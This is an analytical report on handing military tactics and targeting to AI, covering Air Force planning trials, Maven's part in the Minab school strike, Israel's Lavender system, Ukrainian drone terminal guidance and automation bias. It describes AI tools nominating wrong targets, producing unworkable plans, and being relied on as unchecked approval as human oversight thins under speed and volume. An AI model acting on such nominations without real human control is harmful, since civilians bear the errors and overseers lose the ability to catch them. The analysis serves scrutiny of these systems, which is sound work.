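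A separate RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that a single technology seldom causes deterrence to fail alone, and that the danger is greatest when several technologies together aggravate the familiar causes of war. A clash between drones and a battery outside the port would probably end in a diplomatic protest if both governments felt secure. It would be much more dangerous if the neighbour already expected an air raid that night and had set its missiles to fire without human approval.

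## Whether tactical decisions can be separated from strategy

A government that wants fast weapons but also human control of its wars can try to let machines choose how to fight while people decide what the fighting is for. *Neocentaur*, a Modern War Institute article on how officers and AI should share command, recommends a cautious version of this division, in which commanders never let a machine take the lead in strategy and let it lead in operations and tactics only by a deliberate decision. Any such division assumes that delegating a tactical decision does not make it strategic.

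### Payne's division in *I, Warbot*

Payne defended the division in his 2021 book *I, Warbot*. He thought machines were good at tactics because they recognise patterns and calculate quickly, but that strategy needed two abilities they lacked. One was judging what an opponent intends, which he has since largely conceded to language models. The other was creativity. Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review of the book, explains that Payne drew on the work of Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds:

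- Exploratory creativity finds new options within fixed rules, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move against Lee.
- Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way.
- Transformational creativity changes the problem itself. The port's owner might stop planning to retake the port and offer the neighbour a lease.

In Salisbury's account, machines excel at exploring, only appear to combine ideas, and cannot transform a problem at all. The review's example is a chess program, which would be useless at Go. That example is dated, because a language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing. The evidence on transforming a problem is more mixed. In the crisis experiments by Jensen and colleagues and by Payne, models seldom went beyond the problem as given, but that does not prove they can't. A division of labour that depended on this weakness would have to change whenever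 a better model came out.

The book also has a problem that better models would not solve. One of Payne's three proposed rules for fighting machines is that they should understand their commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. A good tactical machine would therefore need the same abilities that he thought machines lacked for strategy.

Payne never claimed that the line between tactics and strategy was sharp. In his 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that tactical activities gradually "pile up into something more significant", and he found it plausible that software would one day decide when to bring up the reserves. He thought there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere above that level where people took over, but he could not say where.

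### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to divide the work differently. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under netting is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for products used with it, and they expect AI to make human judgement more valuable for a similar reason. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and somebody has to decide what to do about each extra prediction.

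Sometimes an officer can settle the judgement in advance. One rule then covers thousands of cases, as it does in an air-defence battery, and power moves to whoever writes the rule. Where the cases vary too much for a rule, each prediction needs a fresh judgement from someone close to events, and power moves down the ranks. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how hard the judgement is and how much data there is:

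| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines do well alone (logistics) | Machines make dangerous errors (mistaken targets) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Tactical decisions fall into all four categories. Shooting down a missile over open sea belongs in the same category as logistics, while attacking a truck beside a village may belong in the same category as command, even if a sergeant makes the decision. The level of war at which a decision is made is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can safely take it over.

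In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) warn that war may not supply the good data and clear judgement that make commercial AI work. They expect uncertainty, friction and controversy instead of quick robotic victories.

### Whether command needs a different logic

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, would leave even less to machines. They argue that command depends on abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to its best explanation, whereas machine learning depends on induction, which extends past patterns to new cases. Suppose supply lorries stop using the coast road for three nights. An analyst using induction would expect the road to be quiet tomorrow too, while one using abduction would look for a reason, such as a damaged bridge, supplies arriving by sea, or a garrison hiding its preparations for an attack.

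Abduction is a routine part of staff work, and *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), a CIA article, calls it the most commonly used type of inference in intelligence. Hunter and Bowen conclude that AI has limited use in both tactical and strategic command, and that more data or computing power will not change this. If they are right, Payne's division already delegates too much to machines.

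They infer what a system can do from how it learns, much as Payne in 2018 inferred how a mind would behave from where it came from. Ataraxos learned from examples, yet its belief network works backwards from an opponent's moves to the hidden pieces that would explain them. AlphaEvolve wrote short programs as possible explanations of how people play rock-paper-scissors, and kept those that predicted best. Philosophers also disagree about whether machine learning is purely inductive. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* reports Luciana Parisi's view that it relies on abduction as well as induction.

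Ataraxos considers only arrangements that the rules of Stratego allow, whereas the garrison's commander can do something no one has listed as a possibility. A language model might think of it, but it might also settle too quickly on the usual explanation. Experiments could show how often models do this, and a better model might do it less.

### Boyd's loop and the argument from speed

The most common reason for delegating tactical decisions to AI is speed. US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) traces the idea to the 1970s and Boyd's work on air combat. When two fighter pilots duel, the one with the faster cycle can change the situation before the other has finished reacting to it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence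 into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that each side's AI will try to "turn inside" the other's loop in this way. *Imaginaries of omniscience* recounts a 2021 warning from an American government commission on AI that the technology would cut the time for decisions "from minutes to seconds".

A simple calculation shows the case for speed. Suppose a launcher's crew is equally likely to drive off in any minute and stays for 20 minutes on average. The chance that the launcher is still there after $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/20}$, which is 47 per cent if people take 15 minutes to confirm and approve a strike and 90 per cent if software takes two. Suppose also that people are wrong about two reported launchers in 100 and the software about five, and that every strike on a launcher still in place destroys it. For every 100 reports, people would destroy 46 launchers and the software 86, with up to three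 more attacks on something that was not a launcher. A town under missile fire might gladly accept those extra mistakes, but ministers might not if one of them hit a school bus. Choosing how fast to strike therefore already involves a judgement about what the war is worth.

Jamming strengthens the case for automation. If the neighbour cuts the radio link, nobody can approve a drone's actions, so it must either carry on alone or abandon its mission. Armies already let people act in these conditions. Breaking Defense (2019) describes the traditional American doctrine of mission command, under which leaders state their aims clearly and let subordinates work out how to achieve them, because conditions change and communications often fail. A government that trusts a lieutenant to act without orders cannot object to a machine merely because it is out of contact. To treat them differently, the government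 needs some reason to think that the lieutenant would notice when the orders no longer served their purpose and the machine would not.

James Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that people who treat Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) as a race have misread it. Boyd's fuller version centres on orientation, the way people use their culture, experience and knowledge of events to make sense of what they observe. Orientation shapes what they look for and which choices occur to them, so people who move through the loop quickly with poor orientation take the wrong action sooner.

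Speed can also defeat the purpose of the fighting. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* warns that a force may run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with its opponent's. Suppose the owner bombs bridges to make the neighbour negotiate, and destroys three before the neighbour's cabinet has met to discuss the first. The cabinet had no chance to respond before losing the second and third bridges, and the owner can no longer threaten to destroy them.

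Johnson was writing about software built for single tasks, but a language model that has read the neighbour's newspapers has some orientation. Even if the software understood the neighbour perfectly, the problem with the bridges would remain, because the cabinet would still need time to meet.

### Human judgement under fire

People under fire often judge badly too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon during a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit two Rangers. Goldfarb and Lindsay mention other failures of judgement in Iraq and Afghanistan, including targeting errors and the abuse of prisoners.

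Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but he wants people to keep the lethal decision in close ground combat. Dividing decisions by surroundings fits the evidence better than dividing them into tactics and strategy. His main reason for wanting people to decide is that computers calculate probabilities and do not judge. But his own decision was reasonable given what he knew, and the information was at fault. He accepts that software combining the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction.

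After the shooting, Ramos immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility. The army could question, retrain or remove him. Being able to hold someone accountable in this way is a reason to keep a person in charge even if a machine shoots the wrong people less often, though it may not persuade the soldiers whom a person would shoot by mistake and a machine would not.

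### One strike on a launcher

The launcher near the coast road shows where a tactical choice can become strategic. Suppose that in the first week of the war ministers let software approve strikes by itself, within three limits. It must be at least 90 per cent confident that the target is a launcher, it must expect no more than two civilian deaths, and it must not strike inside the neighbour's own territory. One night in the third week, a drone finds a launcher under some trees:

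1. The software identifies the launcher with 97 per cent confidence.
2. The engine is running, so the software does not wait for another drone to take a second look.
3. It counts eight people in uniform standing 40 metres away, and no civilians.
4. It compares a small missile, which has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and is dangerous within 15 metres, with a bomb, which has a 95 per cent chance and is dangerous within 60.
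5. It chooses the bomb, which destroys the launcher and kills all eight people.

Each step is tactically sound within the limits. But four of the dead were military advisers sent that week by the neighbour's powerful ally, which now has to decide whether to join the war. The choice of weapon led to this, even though it looked like a simple calculation.

Count a destroyed launcher as 1, so that the bomb scores 0.95 and the missile 0.70. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a group like this includes advisers and a 10 per cent chance that the ally joins the war if they die, and that ministers would give up 200 launchers to keep the ally out. The bomb's score becomes

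$$0.95-0.05\times0.10\times200=-0.05,$$

while the missile, which cannot reach the advisers, still scores 0.70. The bomb is the better choice only if the chance that advisers are present is below 1.25 per cent.

Better software could improve the estimates of 5 and 10 per cent, which are predictions in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, but the figure of 200 is a judgement. A language model given detailed information about the ministers might guess that figure quite accurately, but it would be forecasting a decision they had not yet made. The ministers might disagree, or change their minds after the next day's casualties, and they would have to answer to voters for the result.

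Ministers could add a ban on strikes near foreign advisers. The neighbour could then station an adviser beside every launcher, and the strikes would stop. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of response, because a force that gets better at targeting gives its enemy a reason to present more controversial targets. Just by moving a few people, the neighbour would have forced the ministers to choose between losing aircraft to the launchers and risking war with the ally.

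Human crews have the same problem. General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps wrote in 1999 about the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose conduct in a small action can affect a whole campaign. A pilot at night might not have recognised the advisers either, but one who had heard on the evening news that they were arriving might have asked for guidance before dropping the bomb. A language model could have read the same news, but the three limits did not require the software to check it.

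### Old rules and high tempo

Automation makes this old problem worse partly because software keeps applying a rule after the reasons for it have gone. Suppose the ministers open secret talks on day 12 and agree to the neighbour's request to let food convoys reach the garrison as a sign of good faith. Nobody tells the team that maintains the targeting software, which still lists lorries on the coast road as targets. A human headquarters could make the same mistake, since few officers would know about the talks. But officers who meet every morning to approve targets have a regular occasion to ask whether the list still makes sense. Software that approves targets by itself removes that occasion unless someone puts it back.

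The pace of strikes matters even if machines make no more mistakes than people. Suppose one strike in 1,000 has a consequence that ministers would have wanted to consider beforehand. At 20 strikes a day, this happens on average once every 50 days, and at 200 a day, once every five. A cabinet that needs two weeks to calm an ally after each incident could keep up only at the slower pace. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warns that automation is likely to make military decisions faster and more complex even when people remain in the loop, which could make mistakes more likely.

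Delegating tactics can itself provoke the enemy. Payne recalled in the Carnegie Council interview that players in the RAND wargame on autonomous weapons assumed the other side's systems were more autonomous than their own and felt pressure to escalate before those systems did.

Sending more tactical decisions up to senior people is the obvious remedy, but it also creates problems. Johnson warns of "tactical generals", who can watch every engagement on a screen and are tempted to run it from afar. Junior officers then get less practice at making the decisions they will face alone when jamming cuts the link. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that giving more people a say in each decision can lead to paralysis or political manipulation. In the example of the launcher crew that drives off after 20 minutes on average, waiting an hour for a minister would leave only a 5 per cent chance of finding the launcher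 still there.

### What better machines would change

Some objections to delegation will probably fade. In US Army War College experiments described in Military Strategy Magazine, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. These are serious faults in a planning tool, but other software can handle the arithmetic, maps and records. Claims that machines cannot read intentions or find an unexpected plan also depend on the limits of current models, and some are already out of date.

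The difficulty of testing will last longer. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted an automatic shield against nuclear missiles, because people would be too slow to run one. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) recounts his argument that nobody could write the software without assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day, and that nobody could test it realistically before the war. Programmers had often fixed military software in the field, but a nuclear attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. AI can now write repairs much faster than Parnas's colleagues could, which weakens the last point, but it does not let anyone test the software against the enemy's real plan in advance.

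Other arguments don't concern the machine's ability, so they would hold however much it improved. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that perhaps no amount of intelligence can remove the conflicts and trade-offs in strategic decisions. The port's owner wants the port back, few deaths and the ally out of the war, and may not be able to have all three. A brilliant adviser can show the ministers what they would give up with each choice, but that does not settle which sacrifice they should accept.

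Some writers think AI should have a larger role above the tactical level. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI should shape command decisions because modern war is becoming too fast and complex, though it also says that commanders could become agents of "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". This would be a problem even if the strategies worked, because ministers who cannot follow a plan cannot tell whether it still serves their aims or requires something they would refuse to do.

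People can also make every strategic decision themselves and still depend on a machine for what they believe. Salisbury recalls that in 1979 Soviet officials turned to a KGB computer model called VRYAN, which drew on more than 40,000 measures, to warn them of an American nuclear strike. Only the leaders could order a response, but they relied on the model for part of their understanding of what the Americans intended.

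## What AI tactical planning and targeting have done in trials and in war

Planning software is easier to judge than a strategic warning system such as VRYAN, because its owners can give it and a human staff the same problems and compare the answers. The US Air Force began doing this in April 2025 with the DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. Each trial covers one part of the work of battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The first covered deciding which actions are possible against a given target, and the Air Force reported that software made crews seven times faster without adding mistakes.

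### Ten plans in eight seconds

The DASH-2 trial, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and a team of military programmers watched crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build tools to help. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff using ordinary methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The software was about 400 times faster per plan.

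Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general on the project said it might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target. This error is harder to spot than an absurd plan, because an officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch it.

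*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley of the Air Force's public affairs staff, is more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The two accounts can both be true, since people also make plans that don't work.

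The speed advantage shrinks once somebody has to check the plans. Suppose 70 per cent of plans are sound whoever writes them, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. With software, the officer goes through $1/0.7\approx1.4$ plans on average before finding a sound one, which takes about three minutes. Staff who write their own plans need 5.3 minutes for each, plus two for the check, so a sound plan takes them

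$$\frac{5.3+2}{0.7}\approx 10\text{ minutes}.$$

The software is still three to four times faster, which matters a great deal if the launcher's crew is about to drive off. But most of the 400-fold gain is lost, and the remaining gain depends on the officer noticing the cloud.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so the software would also have to choose which few to show. The triage trap that arises with targets would then arise with plans too.

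### What "viable" meant in DASH-3

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the task was to plan a whole course of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of the problems: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled navy ship. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The tools could produce plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

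Neither Breaking Defense nor the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, defines "viable". Both attribute the figures to the Air Force, but neither names the judges or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. So a viable plan was probably one that crews could carry out with what they had, and whose tactics an experienced officer would accept. Such a plan would not necessarily beat an enemy, and neither account mentions playing the plans out against one who responds.

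The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of seven entries, and the Air Force has not given the others. Part of such a score can be luck. Suppose all seven tools were really equally good, with 80 per cent of their plans sound, and the judges marked 30 plans from each. Chance alone would spread the scores, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{30}}\approx 7\text{ points},$$

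and the highest of seven would come out near 90 on average. Luck on that scale would not explain a gap of 49 points. But if the other six tools had scored 60 per cent, the average would have been only 65, and the headline would have read rather differently.

Reporting the best tool's result has some merit, since an air force would buy that tool and not an average one, though it would then need to test it again on new problems. It would also be fairer to compare the best machine with the best crew. The 48 per cent covers a group that included an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

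Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution. The organisers gave the crews problems outside their usual training, put them under time pressure, and handed them about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. People forgot or misremembered details that the computers retained. The experiment also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data that crews know, and organisers added weather effects by hand. The company with the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

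War also presents staff with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so the machine's memory is an advantage. But the port's owner will not have tidy data on the performance of its neighbour's new missile, and a tool might do much worse if its developers had no time to prepare the data.

Producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an order that crews can carry out. If each step took people 19 minutes, all 13 would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save only 7 per cent of that time. Large savings require software at the other steps too.

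### Joining the steps together

The Air Force tested AI targeting tools in May 2026, in a two-week trial called MASH. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley describes three tools used in sequence. The first recommends what to do about a target, the second ranks the weapons or other means for doing it, and the third adds the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and government software passed the data between them.

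A chain of tools can multiply errors. If each gets its step right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right

$$0.97^3\approx 91\%$$

of the time. At 70 per cent each, the figure is 34. The Air Force has not published accuracy figures for MASH, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still under way. The public evidence is a captain's remark that a task which had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now left time for five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then, which would have made it faster anyway.

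In another trial, in July 2026, teams again built tools to recommend actions and generate plans, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* for the U.S. Air Force. The organisers changed the rules of engagement in the middle of problems. Ohlund told Henley that the trial focused on game theory and on problems without a perfect answer. That focus comes closer to testing whether a plan survives an opponent, but Henley gives no scores.

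In all these trials the Air Force let machines match weapons to targets and draft plans, but kept approval for people. Its terms can mislead. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person *on* the loop as one who makes the final decisions after the computer has done all the recommending, sorting and prioritising. The usual definition for weapons would put that person *in* the loop.

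### Maven

The system that the American military actually uses for much of this is Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google helped until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the software that recognises objects from the Maven Smart System, the map-based program in which staff see the results. A strike can go through it like this:

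1. Recognition software labels possible targets in drone or satellite pictures and draws a yellow box around each.
2. A person confirms or corrects the label, and selects a target.
3. The system proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, comparing how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they have.
4. A person chooses one and orders the strike.
5. The same screen shows video of the result.

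Officers used to move this information by hand among eight or nine systems. Analysts can also question Claude, Maven's language model, in ordinary English, and use it to summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The best-known measure of how much staff Maven saves comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the US cell from the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in the country's history. The comparison covers the number of people needed for a given amount of work, not how many targets each cell got wrong. An exercise also leaves out some of what slowed the cell in Iraq, such as an enemy trying to mislead it, and the figure of 20 probably omits the people elsewhere who maintain the software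 and its data.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these numbers from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and the software has presumably improved since. Speed and accuracy still need separate measurements. At these rates, if analysts labelled 100 objects in the time the software labelled 1,000, the analysts would get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the software would get 600 right and 400 wrong. The software would produce about seven times as many correct labels and 25 times as many mistakes, which would remain until somebody checked the labels.

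The American military first publicly tied Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after bombing targets in Iraq. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, notes reports of up to three civilian deaths and says the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Nobody has shown whether a wrong label contributed to these casualties.

### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a far bigger test. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Staff used to need hours to match proposed targets to the aims of an operation, but in Iran much of that work took minutes.

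Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). This is one commander's judgement, not a measurement, but slower or poorer planning also gets people killed, mostly on the planner's own side.

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher, including 175 or more in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

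The mistake started long before the war. American intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the school stood on land that had belonged to the compound. Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets. By 2017 the Iranians had apparently walled off the school and given it separate entrances, and a 2018 satellite picture shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in corrections, and its replacement is years late.

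So the site went into Maven under its old label. It came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

### What AI contributed to the Minab strike

The Pentagon's own investigation began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the defence secretary's advisers intended to keep it back until after the elections at the earliest. What the public knows about Maven's part therefore comes almost entirely from officials who spoke anonymously, and the claims differ a good deal in strength:

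| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The US military used AI to process intelligence for the campaign | Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has confirmed it |
| The school still had a military label in the targeting database | Officials involved in the investigation, consistent with satellite pictures |
| The site went through Maven and came out as a first-day target | Officials involved in the investigation |
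| Some staff relied on Maven to catch out-of-date intelligence | The same officials |
| A fault in Maven caused the strike | No public evidence, and Palantir denies it |
| An AI system chose the school on its own | No public evidence |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses the last point and reports Cooper's statement that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

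*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who kept the target list. They said the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound would have been on a list that staff had compiled over many years. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new satellite pictures, or even an ordinary internet search, could have prevented the strike.

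The officials' later account supports the first half of this, since the false label was a human error that nobody corrected. It also gives Maven a role that Albergotti's sources did not describe. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir says it was never responsible for the underlying data. After the strike, the company built a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says the feature has already caught some anomalies.

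If the officials are right, the command delegated two tasks to Maven at Minab. It meant to delegate the nomination of first-day targets. It also came to depend on Maven to check whether each candidate was still what the database listed it as, although nobody had decided to delegate that check and the software was not built to do it. This is a form of automation bias, although here staff assumed the software would flag a problem and treated the absence of a flag as approval.

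The strike might have happened without AI, since staff using a slower process had reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the record. But speed and volume made another failure more likely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken that person about 167 hours, or a full week without sleep. Nobody from the team looked at the Minab site, partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. A check of the intelligence behind the target list was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

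UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That finding concerns verification by the force as a whole, and would hold whether or not a computer had processed the list. Senator Kaine's office (2026) had asked the Pentagon in a July letter why the school stayed on the list for years after an analyst's warning, and that remains the central question.

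Nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted targeting from this war. The Pentagon has not published how many of its targets were misidentified, or how the rate compares with earlier wars. The mistake in Minab is known because so many children died there, but a strike on a wrongly labelled warehouse might never come to light. Counting Minab as the only mistake among more than 1,000 first-day targets would give a rate below 0.1 per cent, which could be too low.

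### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call on Lavender, a system used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

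The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let staff adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Another program signalled when a man on the lists had gone home, where the air force often bombed him with his family. The officers said the army at first accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

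The Israeli army disputed the central part of this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it is allowed to attack, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the legal conditions.

Both the army and the officers described a computer that gathers information about individuals and an analyst who is supposed to decide. Their accounts differ on what the analysts did in practice. The army described its rules, which can be ignored during a bombing campaign, while the officers described their daily work. The six officers, all anonymous, are a small part of a large army, though they agreed on a good deal. The army's records of how long analysts spent on each name could settle most of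 the question, but it has not released them.

According to the officers, the army delegated the identification and nomination of targets to AI, and its own approval became close to a formality. The reported error rate is 10 per cent, so about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The true rate may be higher. The army's own staff judged the sample, and one officer told Abraham that the training examples had included civil defence workers, so some people counted as correct may not have been fighters. The rate would also rise if staff lowered the score at which a person became a target, as the officers said they did when commanders demanded more targets.

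Older military software would have been easier to examine. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes how early decision-support systems, from the 1970s on, relied on decision trees that people wrote, whereas newer ones learn from data. An investigator can read a decision tree and find the faulty branch. To check a learned score, the investigator has to test the system on people whose status is already known, and in Gaza that knowledge was missing.

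### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, both sides use machines for a much narrower job. Small explosive drones usually depend on a pilot who steers by live video. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where jamming is strongest and where the drone drops so low that hills or buildings block the signal. Terminal guidance takes over for the last part of the flight:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the video screen.
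2. A small computer on the drone stores what the marked object looks like.
3. It finds the object again in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture.
4. If the link drops, the drone carries on and hits whatever the computer is following.

The pilot has already detected, identified and approved the target, and delegates only the end of the strike to the computer. Under the American definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck in the final seconds, or if the computer loses the truck in smoke and locks on to something similar.

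Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for CSIS, estimated that such guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs on average almost seven drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it. The estimate comes from the field, not a controlled trial, and does not include how often drones hit the wrong thing after the link failed.

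Finding targets without a pilot is much harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. In the port example, software can follow a launcher that a pilot has pointed out far more dependably than it can find one under farm netting. Matviyuk also saw in the Minab school strike a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

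Ukraine has gone further against targets that are exposed and easy to identify. In June 2025 its security service, the SBU, smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers on their airfields. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route, and that their warheads then detonated automatically at the chosen targets. A bomber parked on open concrete is large and has a distinctive shape, so AI is very unlikely to confuse it with a civilian building such as a school. Other units avoid losing the signal to jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical cable, which lets the pilot see the target, and turn away from it, until the last moment.

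## How well people supervise machine recommendations

A Ukrainian pilot flying a drone by optical cable and an Israeli officer spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender were both humans in the loop, but only the pilot was well placed to stop a mistake.

### What an approval adds

Suppose the port owner's software marks a truck near the coast road as a missile launcher, and an officer must approve the strike. If the officer sees the same blurred picture with the word "launcher" already on it, the approval adds very little protection against error, because whatever misled the software may mislead the officer too. It adds much more if the officer can send another drone to look from the other side, or knows that a farm there keeps a long tanker under netting.

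Using such knowledge takes time, and a faster machine leaves less of it. The numbers below are hypothetical. Ten officers work ten hours a day, and 3 per cent of the software's nominations are wrong:

| | 1,000 nominations a day | 5,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each nomination | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Wrong nominations | 30 | 150 |
| Share of these that officers catch | 60% | 30% |
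| Wrong approvals | 12 | 105 |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but five times as many nominations lead to almost nine times as many wrong approvals. To keep wrong approvals at 12, the officers would have to catch 92 per cent of the errors with only 72 seconds for each nomination. Maven has already cut some targeting work from hours to minutes, so this increase in volume is realistic. However, nobody has published data on how often officers catch such errors in a war.

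Officers can also err by rejecting sound nominations. If they reject one in ten of these on the slower day, they lose 97 real targets while stopping 18 mistakes.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, comes in two forms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines an error of commission as acting on a wrong recommendation, such as approving the strike on the farmer's tanker. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as the staff did when they relied on Maven to flag problems before the Minab strike.

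The bias can persist despite a great deal of contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how faulty accounting software led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 of its branch managers. Post Office officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were thieves than that the software was at fault.

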